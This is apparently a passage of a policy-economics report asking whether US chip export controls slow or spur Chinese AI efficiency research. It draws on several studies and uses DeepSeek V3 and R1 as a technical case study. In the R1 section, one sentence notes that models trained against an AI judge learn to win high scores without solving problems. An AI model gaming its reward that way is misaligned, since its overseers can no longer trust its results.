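More recent research has found conflicting effects of the Entity List, the American government's register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without permission. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that the listings raised the R&D intensity of Chinese firms by 16.58% in the following year, partly through government subsidies, but had little effect, or even a negative one, on what the firms invented. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compared listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending or intensity. *Technological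 Decoupling?* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues) found that listed firms produced fewer and worse patents, mainly because they worked less with inventors in the United States. The effect was smaller for firms that already held many patents.

R&D intensity can rise without a firm doing more research. It is usually measured as R&D spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls and spending stays the same. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that listing reduced firms' revenue, employment and assets. Listing can also scare off partners and customers, so its effects are not due only to the scarcity of one input. These studies therefore provide little evidence about compute, but they show that firms under sanctions do not reliably invent more.

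### A change in what Chinese researchers publish

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied AI research directly. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics connected with scarce compute, including more efficient training, lower memory use and the compression of trained models. For each topic, they tracked how the difference between Chinese and American output changed from the third quarter of 2022, just before the first broad chip controls. China's output rose relative to America's in areas such as compression, inference and efficient ways to adapt an existing model.

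This is what induced innovation predicts, but the measure cannot distinguish a change of direction from general growth. Suppose each country produces 100 papers on a topic, and China then doubles its output on every topic in AI while America's stays the same. The measure rises by 100 even though Chinese researchers devote the same share of their work to the topic. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI publications grew quickly over these years. They also counted each author of a paper separately, so larger teams would raise the figure too. Comparing the share of each country's AI research devoted to the topic would be more informative.

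The topics are also broad. They include running models on phones and other small devices, which interests even researchers who have plenty of training chips. Jin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with an effect of the controls, but do not claim to have shown one. Even a clear change in research topics would not show how much compute the resulting methods saved.

### Why efficiency research needs compute

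Researchers rarely know in advance whether a new training method will work. They train models with and without it, usually small ones first, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes if the results are good. The operations they spend on such research runs, as opposed to the final training run, are their experimental compute. Economists represent this kind of dependence with an ideas-production equation, which relates the speed of discovery to what goes into research. A simple version for AI is

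dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^l,

where A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is experimental compute. The exponent l describes how much more a developer discovers with more experiments. If l is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of improvement, and if l is 0.5, doubling E multiplies it by only about 1.4. The exponent b describes how much harder discovery becomes as methods improve. If b is zero, a constant amount of experimentation produces the same percentage gain every year. If b is positive, the percentage gain shrinks unless E grows.

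This illustration uses invented numbers. It assumes that l is 0.5 and that progress is also proportional to the share of research effort aimed at saving compute. If a control cuts E to a quarter, the square root of E halves, and so does progress. To return to its earlier rate of progress, the developer would have to double the share of effort it gives to efficiency, say from 20% to 40%. A developer that already gave efficiency 60% of its effort could not double its share. Scarcity therefore has less room to make up the loss when laboratories already give efficiency a large share of their effort while compute is plentiful.

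The answer depends heavily on l. After the same cut to a quarter, the share would have to quadruple if l were 1, but rise by only about a third if l were 0.2. The illustration also makes scarcity look more favorable to efficiency research by assuming that twice the effort yields twice the progress, when additional researchers often pursue less promising ideas or duplicate one another's work.

The equation also shows how the loss changes over time. Suppose the control removes three quarters of E once, after which E grows as fast as before. The developer's progress slows at first, then recovers because easier improvements remain to be found. With l at 0.5, b at 1 and no change in the direction of research, its efficiency eventually settles at half the level it would have reached without the control. If efficiency improves threefold a year, this puts the developer seven or eight months behind.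 A control that keeps slowing the growth of E lowers the rate of progress for as long as it lasts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model of this kind, with experimental compute as the input to research, and calls that assumption contestable.

The equation leaves out what a developer learns from its rivals' publications, which can make its models more efficient even while its own discoveries slow down.

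### How much compute past discoveries took

If useful experiments are small enough, a compute shortage may hardly affect them. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. He found the paper behind each innovation and added up the compute for the experiments it reported, recording both the total number of operations and the combined speed of the chips.

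Many of the experiments were small. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and trained each model on one machine with eight chips. Together those chips had less than a tenth of the speed of a single Nvidia H100. Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 innovations would have fitted within a cap on total operations set at the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half within a cap on hardware set at eight H100s.

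The two caps affect different innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, mostly because they are faster ways to do a calculation whose result is already known. A researcher can check such a method without training a whole model. But several of the nine spread work across many chips and can be tested properly only on a large cluster. Five of the nine used at least twice the hardware that the eight-chip cap would allow, and one used the equivalent of almost 500 H100s.

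Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for the experiments it requires. His data support this better for the past than for the future. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations required grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Both grew much faster than computing power per dollar, which rose about 1.3-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

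All eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's list used more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and seven of them used over 1,500 times as much as the Transformer paper. Five of the eight came from DeepSeek, which used between 2.8 × 10^21 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP on each. The company best known for efficiency under export controls was therefore running experiments well above the GPT-2 cap. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so his list probably gives DeepSeek too large a share.

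His estimates count only the compute used for experiments that appeared in a successful paper. They omit the failed ideas and early trials that came before it, the earlier research on which the innovation depends, and much of the later work that showed it still helped in large models. The real amounts were higher, perhaps much higher. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to be careful with it, so they may have used more than they needed.

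Barnett also notes that his data come from a period in which leading laboratories had relatively abundant compute. Under a tight limit, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for innovations that take little compute to find. That would make caps less effective than his figures suggest. He has no data on how large this adjustment would be, and the argument from scarcity depends on its size.

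Barnett's method is also limited in that it shows only whether an innovation would have been possible under a cap, not how long a laboratory would take to find it if it could test only a quarter as many ideas. A country can have enough hardware to run each experiment on his list and still make slower progress because it cannot run as many of them at once.

### Cheap discoveries and large gains

Counting innovations also gives a small saving the same weight as a large one. Sanderson and colleagues asked which kinds of gain a developer short of compute could find and use. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in larger runs. Compute-dependent advances closely resemble the scale-dependent gains in the MIT research on the Transformer.

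Researchers used published results to estimate the gain from seven techniques, then tested five of them in two small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps. Most of the techniques change how a Transformer performs attention, the step in which it relates the words of a passage to one another.

| Technique | What it does | Gain estimated from published results | Gain measured at 50 million parameters | Gain measured at 110 million parameters |
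|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaces word-by-word reading with attention | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses part of the model for each word | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some earlier words | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory needed to run a model | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of words | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
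| Layer normalisation | Keeps a network's internal values stable | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data around the chip | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

A gain below 1 means the technique wasted compute. FlashAttention has a gain of about 1 because it does not reduce the number of training steps, but it cut training time by 22% for the smaller model and 34% for the larger one.

Sanderson and colleagues class the first four techniques as compute-dependent and the last three as compute-independent. They conclude that developers could keep improving their models if the supply of compute stopped growing, though the largest gains come from advances that need scale. Sparse attention looked like a bad idea in the smaller model but was almost neutral in the larger one, so a researcher with only enough compute for the smaller test might have been misled into dropping it.

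The experiments are too small to support the classification firmly. Neither compute-dependent technique produced a gain at either size, so the claim that they help larger models rests on other people's results. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank as the model grew. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. Some of the discoveries that a developer can make with few chips may therefore be less useful in large models. The estimates from published results are rough too. The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which differed in many other ways.

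A discovery can take little compute to make and still depend on large-scale computing for its value. The Transformer paper used some of the least compute of any in Barnett's list, yet it has one of the largest gains. A chip shortage would not have prevented anyone from inventing the Transformer, but it would have limited how much they gained from it.

Advances that work at every scale do not necessarily favour poorer laboratories either. Anyone can test them at small scale, but a company with more compute can test more of them and automate more of the search. Dean describes a process at Google in which researchers try many ideas at small scale, repeat the promising ones at medium scale and move those that still work into larger experiments. A laboratory with fewer chips can run the same process, but with fewer ideas at each stage.

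### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A developer short of compute could try to compensate by hiring more researchers or choosing experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, the developer can largely replace compute with research labour, but if it is near 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

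Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could accelerate progress without more chips, but their estimate applies equally to human researchers whose supply of chips is cut. They measured how much more compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses about 2.6% more compute per employee. This suggests that compute and labor can readily replace each other.

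Their alternative model assumes that researchers need to experiment at nearly the size of the company's largest models. A fixed amount of compute therefore allows fewer useful experiments as those models grow. This version uses research compute divided by training compute, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero implies that researchers and large experiments are almost perfect complements, so hiring more people would do almost nothing to make up for missing chips.

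The two models have opposite implications for scarcity, and the data are not enough to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that if the true ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for large experiments could be badly wrong. The finding of easy substitution also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowered the elasticity in the basic model from above 1 to 0.89.

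Under the alternative model, an export control that cuts a company's research compute and training compute by the same factor would change which improvements the company finds more than how many. Because the ratio between the two would stay the same, the company could run as many experiments as before at the size of its own largest AI model, which would now be smaller. It would therefore keep improving its methods for that size at the old pace. But it could no longer test ideas at the size of its rivals' models, so it could not discover gains that appear only at that size.

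### Where research compute goes

Evidence suggests that companies use a large part of their compute for experiments. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with their estimates of what it cost to train the companies' released models. They made the same comparison for OpenAI, using an earlier estimate for 2024.

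| Company | Yearly spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Shares of operations would differ because chips stand idle more often during research than during a final run. The estimate for MiniMax is particularly uncertain because Denain and Wu had to guess the compute used for one video model, which accounts for about 40% of the company's training compute. Without MiniMax's video models, the share for final runs falls to about 12%.

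A cut in a developer's compute therefore mostly reduces its research, unless it makes its final runs smaller to protect that research. The two Chinese companies were still experimenting. Even MiniMax spent more than three quarters of its R&D compute, about $109 million, on something other than final runs. At the midpoints of the prices and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, that money buys roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 250 times what DeepSeek reported for the innovation that took the most compute. If chip utilisation during research is only a fifth as high, the total is still 50 times DeepSeek's figure. This supports Barnett's view that developers under the controls have enough compute for the experiments behind any single innovation.

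But OpenAI's budget was 35 times as large as MiniMax's. If discovery rises with the square root of experimental compute, as in the illustration above, OpenAI would discover about six times as much with the same effort. MiniMax could close that gap by redirecting its research only if OpenAI devoted less than a sixth of its own effort to efficiency. The difference probably reflects money more than export controls, so the comparison shows how having less compute sets a laboratory back but does not isolate the effect of the controls.

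Companies behind the leaders can also save compute on experiments. Denain and Wu point out that these companies can learn which ideas are worth trying from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leaders' models, so they should be able to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to settle the question.

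### The net effect

In May 2025, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong suggested in *Archimedes's Shortform* (Archimedes, 2025) that export controls might speed up AI worldwide, because Chinese laboratories short of compute would concentrate on efficiency and publish their methods, and American companies would then apply these with far more chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed, replying that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, and perhaps the main one. He thought that well-enforced controls could plausibly cut Chinese companies' compute by a factor of three, which would slow their algorithmic progress substantially.

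Archimedes accepted that the controls slow China down but treated their effect on the world as a separate question. If Chinese researchers would otherwise have repeated Western laboratories' work, the world loses little when they do less of it, and it gains when scarcity leads them in a new direction. But Archimedes conceded that the loss of research probably outweighs the benefit of greater variety, and neither writer had numbers to settle the question.

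The published evidence favours Greenblatt's view that scarcity slows a developer's own efficiency research, though not decisively. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of experimental compute, a developer would have to raise the share of effort it devotes to efficiency by 73% to offset a threefold cut in compute. That would be difficult for the laboratories with the most compute, which already work hard on efficiency. Scarcity could still speed up research where the cut is small, where useful experiments need little compute, or where the developer has neglected savings that its particular hardware makes possible. Barnett's list suggests that useful low-compute experiments were common until a few years ago and are becoming rarer.

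A large cut in compute would therefore most likely lead a developer to discover less in total, with a larger share of its discoveries aimed at saving compute. No published study has measured the compute-equivalent gains of similar developers with different supplies of chips, so whether scarcity speeds up or slows down efficiency research overall is still a matter of judgement. The world could gain even if the constrained developer loses, but only if that developer finds methods that better-supplied laboratories would not soon have found themselves.

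## DeepSeek V3 and R1 as a test case

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that trained its best-known models on chips Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before it answers. Both came close to the best American models on many tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million. On 27 January the NASDAQ stock index fell by more than 3%, and commentators began to debate whether the export controls had failed or even helped China.

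The two models make a useful test case because DeepSeek published their weights and described its methods in detail. Analysts can examine whether each method solves a problem that export controls created or saves resources that every developer would like to save.

### The H800 chip

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within the American export limits of October 2022. The H800 is nearly the same chip as the H100 that American companies used. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, lists two differences. The H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models. Its NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, carries 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900.

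Each of DeepSeek's servers held eight chips. To make up for the slower NVLink, DeepSeek gave every chip its own link to InfiniBand, the network that connects the servers. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the H800's NVLink carries 200. Communication inside a server was therefore about four times as fast as communication between servers. With H100s, the ratio would have been nine to one.

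The controls thus slowed the chip's exchange of data with other chips but not its AI arithmetic. Slower exchange still matters when training a large model, because the model is too big for one chip and the chips have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout the run.

### How V3 works

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a Transformer with 61 layers, each with an attention step followed by a network that processes each token separately. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek split that network into 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, runs only the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted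 by score.

This design can go wrong if a few experts attract most of the tokens, because the chips that hold them fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects which experts the layer picks but not how much weight their outputs get. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, using this correction instead of the penalty raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3, although the MMLU score fell by about a point.

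Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the finished model runs. To produce the next token, a Transformer uses numbers called keys and values for every token that came before, and it keeps them in memory to avoid recalculating them. With ordinary attention, a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 of these numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them into a vector of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and stores another 64 that record the token's position. Over all 61 layers, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a simpler way of saving memory. A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, would take up 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama.

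DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Developers more commonly trained with 16-bit numbers, which take twice the memory and, in theory, twice the time. But the 8-bit format DeepSeek chose can represent only eight values between one power of two and the next, and its range is narrow. If a program scales a large table of numbers so that the biggest one fits, a single extreme value can shrink the others so much that few distinct values are left to represent them. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data flowing through the model and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights.

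The H800 chip was a second source of error. When it multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a DeepSeek test with 4,096 products in each sum, the error reached nearly 2%. So after every 128 products, DeepSeek's program moves the subtotal to a part of the chip that adds with 32 bits. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the choice of experts, in higher precision. DeepSeek trained two smaller models this way on about a trillion tokens each, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave.

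The fourth method, multi-token prediction, gives the model more to learn from the same text. V3 has a small extra module that predicts the token after next, and DeepSeek added this module's error to the training objective with a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1. In a trial on the 229-billion-parameter model, the score on the programming test rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while MMLU again fell by about a point. The finished model can also use the module to predict one token further ahead as it writes. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are right, which makes V3 produce text 1.8 times as fast.

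### Working around slow connections

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to the chips holding its eight experts and back. According to DeepSeek, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

DeepSeek's main solution was DualPipe, a schedule that overlaps calculation with communication. The model's layers are divided among 16 groups of chips, and batches of text pass through these groups in sequence. DualPipe pairs two batches so that the chips calculate for one while the other's data is in transit. It also feeds in batches from both ends of the sequence, which leaves fewer chips idle but requires each group to hold two copies of its weights. If calculation and communication take equally long, a perfect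 overlap halves the training time. DeepSeek came close to a perfect overlap, but managing the traffic took up 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip.

V3 reduced the traffic further by sending each token to at most four servers. Without this limit, a token whose eight experts sat in eight different servers would have to cross the slow network eight times. The data crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside.

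DeepSeek also trained without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the calculations in each layer among several chips. The technique requires constant exchange over NVLink, and Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided it because the H800's limited bandwidth made it inefficient. Without it, each chip has to hold more of the model's data, so DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere. For example, the chips discard some intermediate results and recalculate them when needed.

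The methods differ in how closely they relate to the weakness of the H800.

| Method | What it saves | Does it answer the slower NVLink? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | No, it creates more traffic |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when the model runs | No |
| 8-bit training | Time per operation, and memory | No, though it also shrinks some of the traffic |
| Multi-token prediction | Training text, and time when the model runs | No |
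| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Partly |
| Limit of four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Only indirectly |
| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside servers | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues present the four-server limit as a response to the H800, but it reduces the load on the network between servers, which the export rules hadn't slowed. It should work at least as well on H100s, whose NVLink is even faster relative to InfiniBand. DualPipe mostly hides traffic created by mixture of experts, and DeepSeek's report notes that the schedule has advantages even where communication is light. The imprecise addition in 8-bit arithmetic is a flaw of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100. Only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, with the memory savings that made it possible, follows directly from the export controls, which left the H800 with slower NVLink.

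### Training compute and cost

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Two are for making the prediction and four for working out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of the European threshold. Zhao and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 250 billion operations per token, which comes to 3.7 × 10^24.

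The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek's published figures for V3 are at least consistent with each other, though some people suspected that the company had used more compute than it admitted. The figures imply that each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a third of the theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia chips of this generation. That rate is unremarkable, so DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

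The $5.6 million is still a poor measure of what V3 cost to develop. DeepSeek's report says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, data purchases and building the cluster. The 5,000 hours of post-training can't include the time spent training the early R1 model that generated many of V3's training examples in mathematics and programming.

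DeepSeek published enough to estimate some of the compute used for the missing research. It tested 8-bit arithmetic, multi-token prediction and the new way of balancing experts, each on a model of about 16 billion parameters and on one of about 230 billion. If every comparison took two runs at each size, the rule of thumb gives a total of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to a fifth of V3's main training run. This estimate covers only experiments that worked and that DeepSeek chose to report. At the three companies for which Denain and Wu compared spending, final training runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on R&D compute. If the same held for V3, DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute. This range is a guess, but it gives a better idea of the scale than the headline figure.

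### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

The comparison most favourable to V3 is with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Llama is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and it needs 2,448 billion operations per token in training. V3 needs about a tenth of that compute to train on the same amount of text. DeepSeek tested the base versions of both models, before post-training, along with Qwen2.5 72B, a smaller dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

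| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per training token, in billions | 2,448 | 394 | 250 |
| Error in predicting varied text (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

The tenfold saving in five months is far above the usual estimates of the yearly trend, partly because Llama 3.1 405B was not an especially efficient model. Qwen needed less than a sixth as many operations per token as Llama and did better on three of the four tests in the table. V3 needed about a third fewer operations than Qwen and beat it on all four tests, a clear improvement but a much smaller one than over Llama. Developers also choose their training text partly with such tests in mind, and DeepSeek had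 increased the share of mathematics and programming in the text it used for V3.

The error in predicting varied text depends less on that choice, and here V3 almost equalled Llama while Qwen was well behind. By this measure, the tenfold saving looks real. Judging by the two studies that Forethought cites, mixture of experts alone would be expected to save about that much. Lepikhin and colleagues had already described a large mixture-of-experts model in 2021. DeepSeek's version divides the work more finely among the experts and sets one aside to process every token.

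GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, offers another comparison. It took on the order of 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the time V3 came out 21 months later. V3 used roughly twice that amount, but it was also a better model than GPT-4, since it outscored the newer GPT-4o on most of the tests DeepSeek ran. V3 was therefore probably on the trend or moderately ahead of it, though the compute estimate for GPT-4 is rough and the two models' capabilities are hard to compare exactly. V3 seemed like a sudden leap partly because people compared it with a dense model, and partly because they compared the cost of one training run with other companies' entire budgets.

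### How R1 learned to reason

R1 started from the base version of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, in which the model learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples from people. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and receives a reward based on how well it did. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, however it got there, and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

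DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model to judge the reasoning. Models trained against such a judge tend to learn to get high scores from it without solving the problem, and keeping the judge up to date takes compute.

For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The training method compares every answer with the rest of its group and gives it an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

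where r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less so. A rare success on a hard problem counts for more than one of many successes on an easy problem. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the group teaches the model nothing, so the problems have to be of suitable difficulty.

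The weights change so as to maximise, on average over the group,

min(p_i × A_i, clip(p_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D.

Here p_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits p_i to a range set by ε, which removes the incentive to change the model too far in response to one batch of answers. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, is the weight on D.

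An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced this method, called group relative policy optimisation, to save training resources. The standard method at the time trained a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead, so it doesn't need a second model.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, which makes about 5.3 million answers in total. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try different approaches, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

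To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct solutions, which DeepSeek combined with some 200,000 examples of other tasks for another round of ordinary training. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

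Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating the practice examples took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. That figure applies only to a developer that already has V3, whose training took 19 times as many chip-hours. It also omits the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

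R1 was cheap to train partly because of V3's design. Much of the work in training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning is generating millions of long answers, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed of this step a critical bottleneck. V3 can generate answers quickly because it uses few parameters per token and little memory for earlier text. No part of R1's training method is specific to the H800, and OpenAI, which had many more chips, released o1 first. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek's method was more efficient.

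### The dispute of early 2025

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings on 29 January 2025, argues that easy access to computing power takes away the pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers could not add more chips, so they looked for more efficient ways to train and found some that their American counterparts had not. US export controls may therefore have sped up the progress they were meant to slow.

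DeepSeek's technical report, which the commentary offers as evidence, can't show what American companies had failed to find. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang pointed out that same winter that the leading American companies keep their best work private, while DeepSeek publishes its own. OpenAI or Google may already have known about a method that was new to the public. Several of V3's methods had also been public before its release. Gloeckle and colleagues had published a form of multi-token prediction earlier in 2024, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although no openly released large model was known to have used it.

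The Brookings commentary also faults the controls for a thriving black market in controlled chips and for how easily Chinese companies could rent computing capacity abroad. But the better these routes worked, the less scarcity there was to spur innovation. The controls could have been leaky and still caused some hardship, but anyone who argues both points needs to say how severe the shortage was.

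Heim and Huang thought the export controls had hardly begun to take effect. In their view, serious restrictions date only from October 2023, when the United States extended its rules to chips like the H800. Until then Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China, and for DeepSeek's purposes it performed much like the H100. Chinese companies were still using data centres that had been filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions, and would feel the controls only when they needed to replace or expand those data centres. American companies were already building data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips.

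If the controls had barely taken effect, V3's success and efficiency do not show that they failed or backfired. DeepSeek's own papers suggest that the controls did have some effect. Zhao and colleagues describe the extra work that the slower NVLink caused. They also write that the network they built for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand. This is the most direct statement from DeepSeek's engineers that the rules limited the size of their cluster.

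DeepSeek's total number of chips is less certain. Heim and Huang write that it operated the first cluster of 10,000 A100s in Asia and reportedly had 50,000 H800s as well, besides whatever it rented. If the second figure is right, V3 took about 4% of the H800s for two months. The two accounts can both be true, because a company may own many chips that are not connected in one cluster or that are busy with research and customers. But DeepSeek has not confirmed the reported 50,000 in its papers. The figure matters because a company with that many H800s would be short of chips only by the standards of the largest American developers.

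Heim and Huang also infer from the size of these clusters that DeepSeek may have needed a lot of compute to learn how to use less, since finding efficient methods takes trial and error. Barnett's figures support this, as they put DeepSeek's experiments well above his GPT-2 cap. A much more severe shortage might have prevented DeepSeek from testing its methods at a convincing scale.

Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He also estimated that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power to achieve the same results, and that getting less out of its training data doubled that again, to four times.

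Heim and Huang present this as a disadvantage in compute, but taken literally it is a statement about efficiency. Liang was saying that his company needed more compute than its best rivals for the same result, the opposite of what one would expect if scarcity had made Chinese developers the more efficient ones. He gave no measurements, V3 and R1 may have narrowed the gap, and a founder who complains about an embargo has reasons to make it sound serious. But his view fits badly with the idea that DeepSeek was better off with fewer chips.

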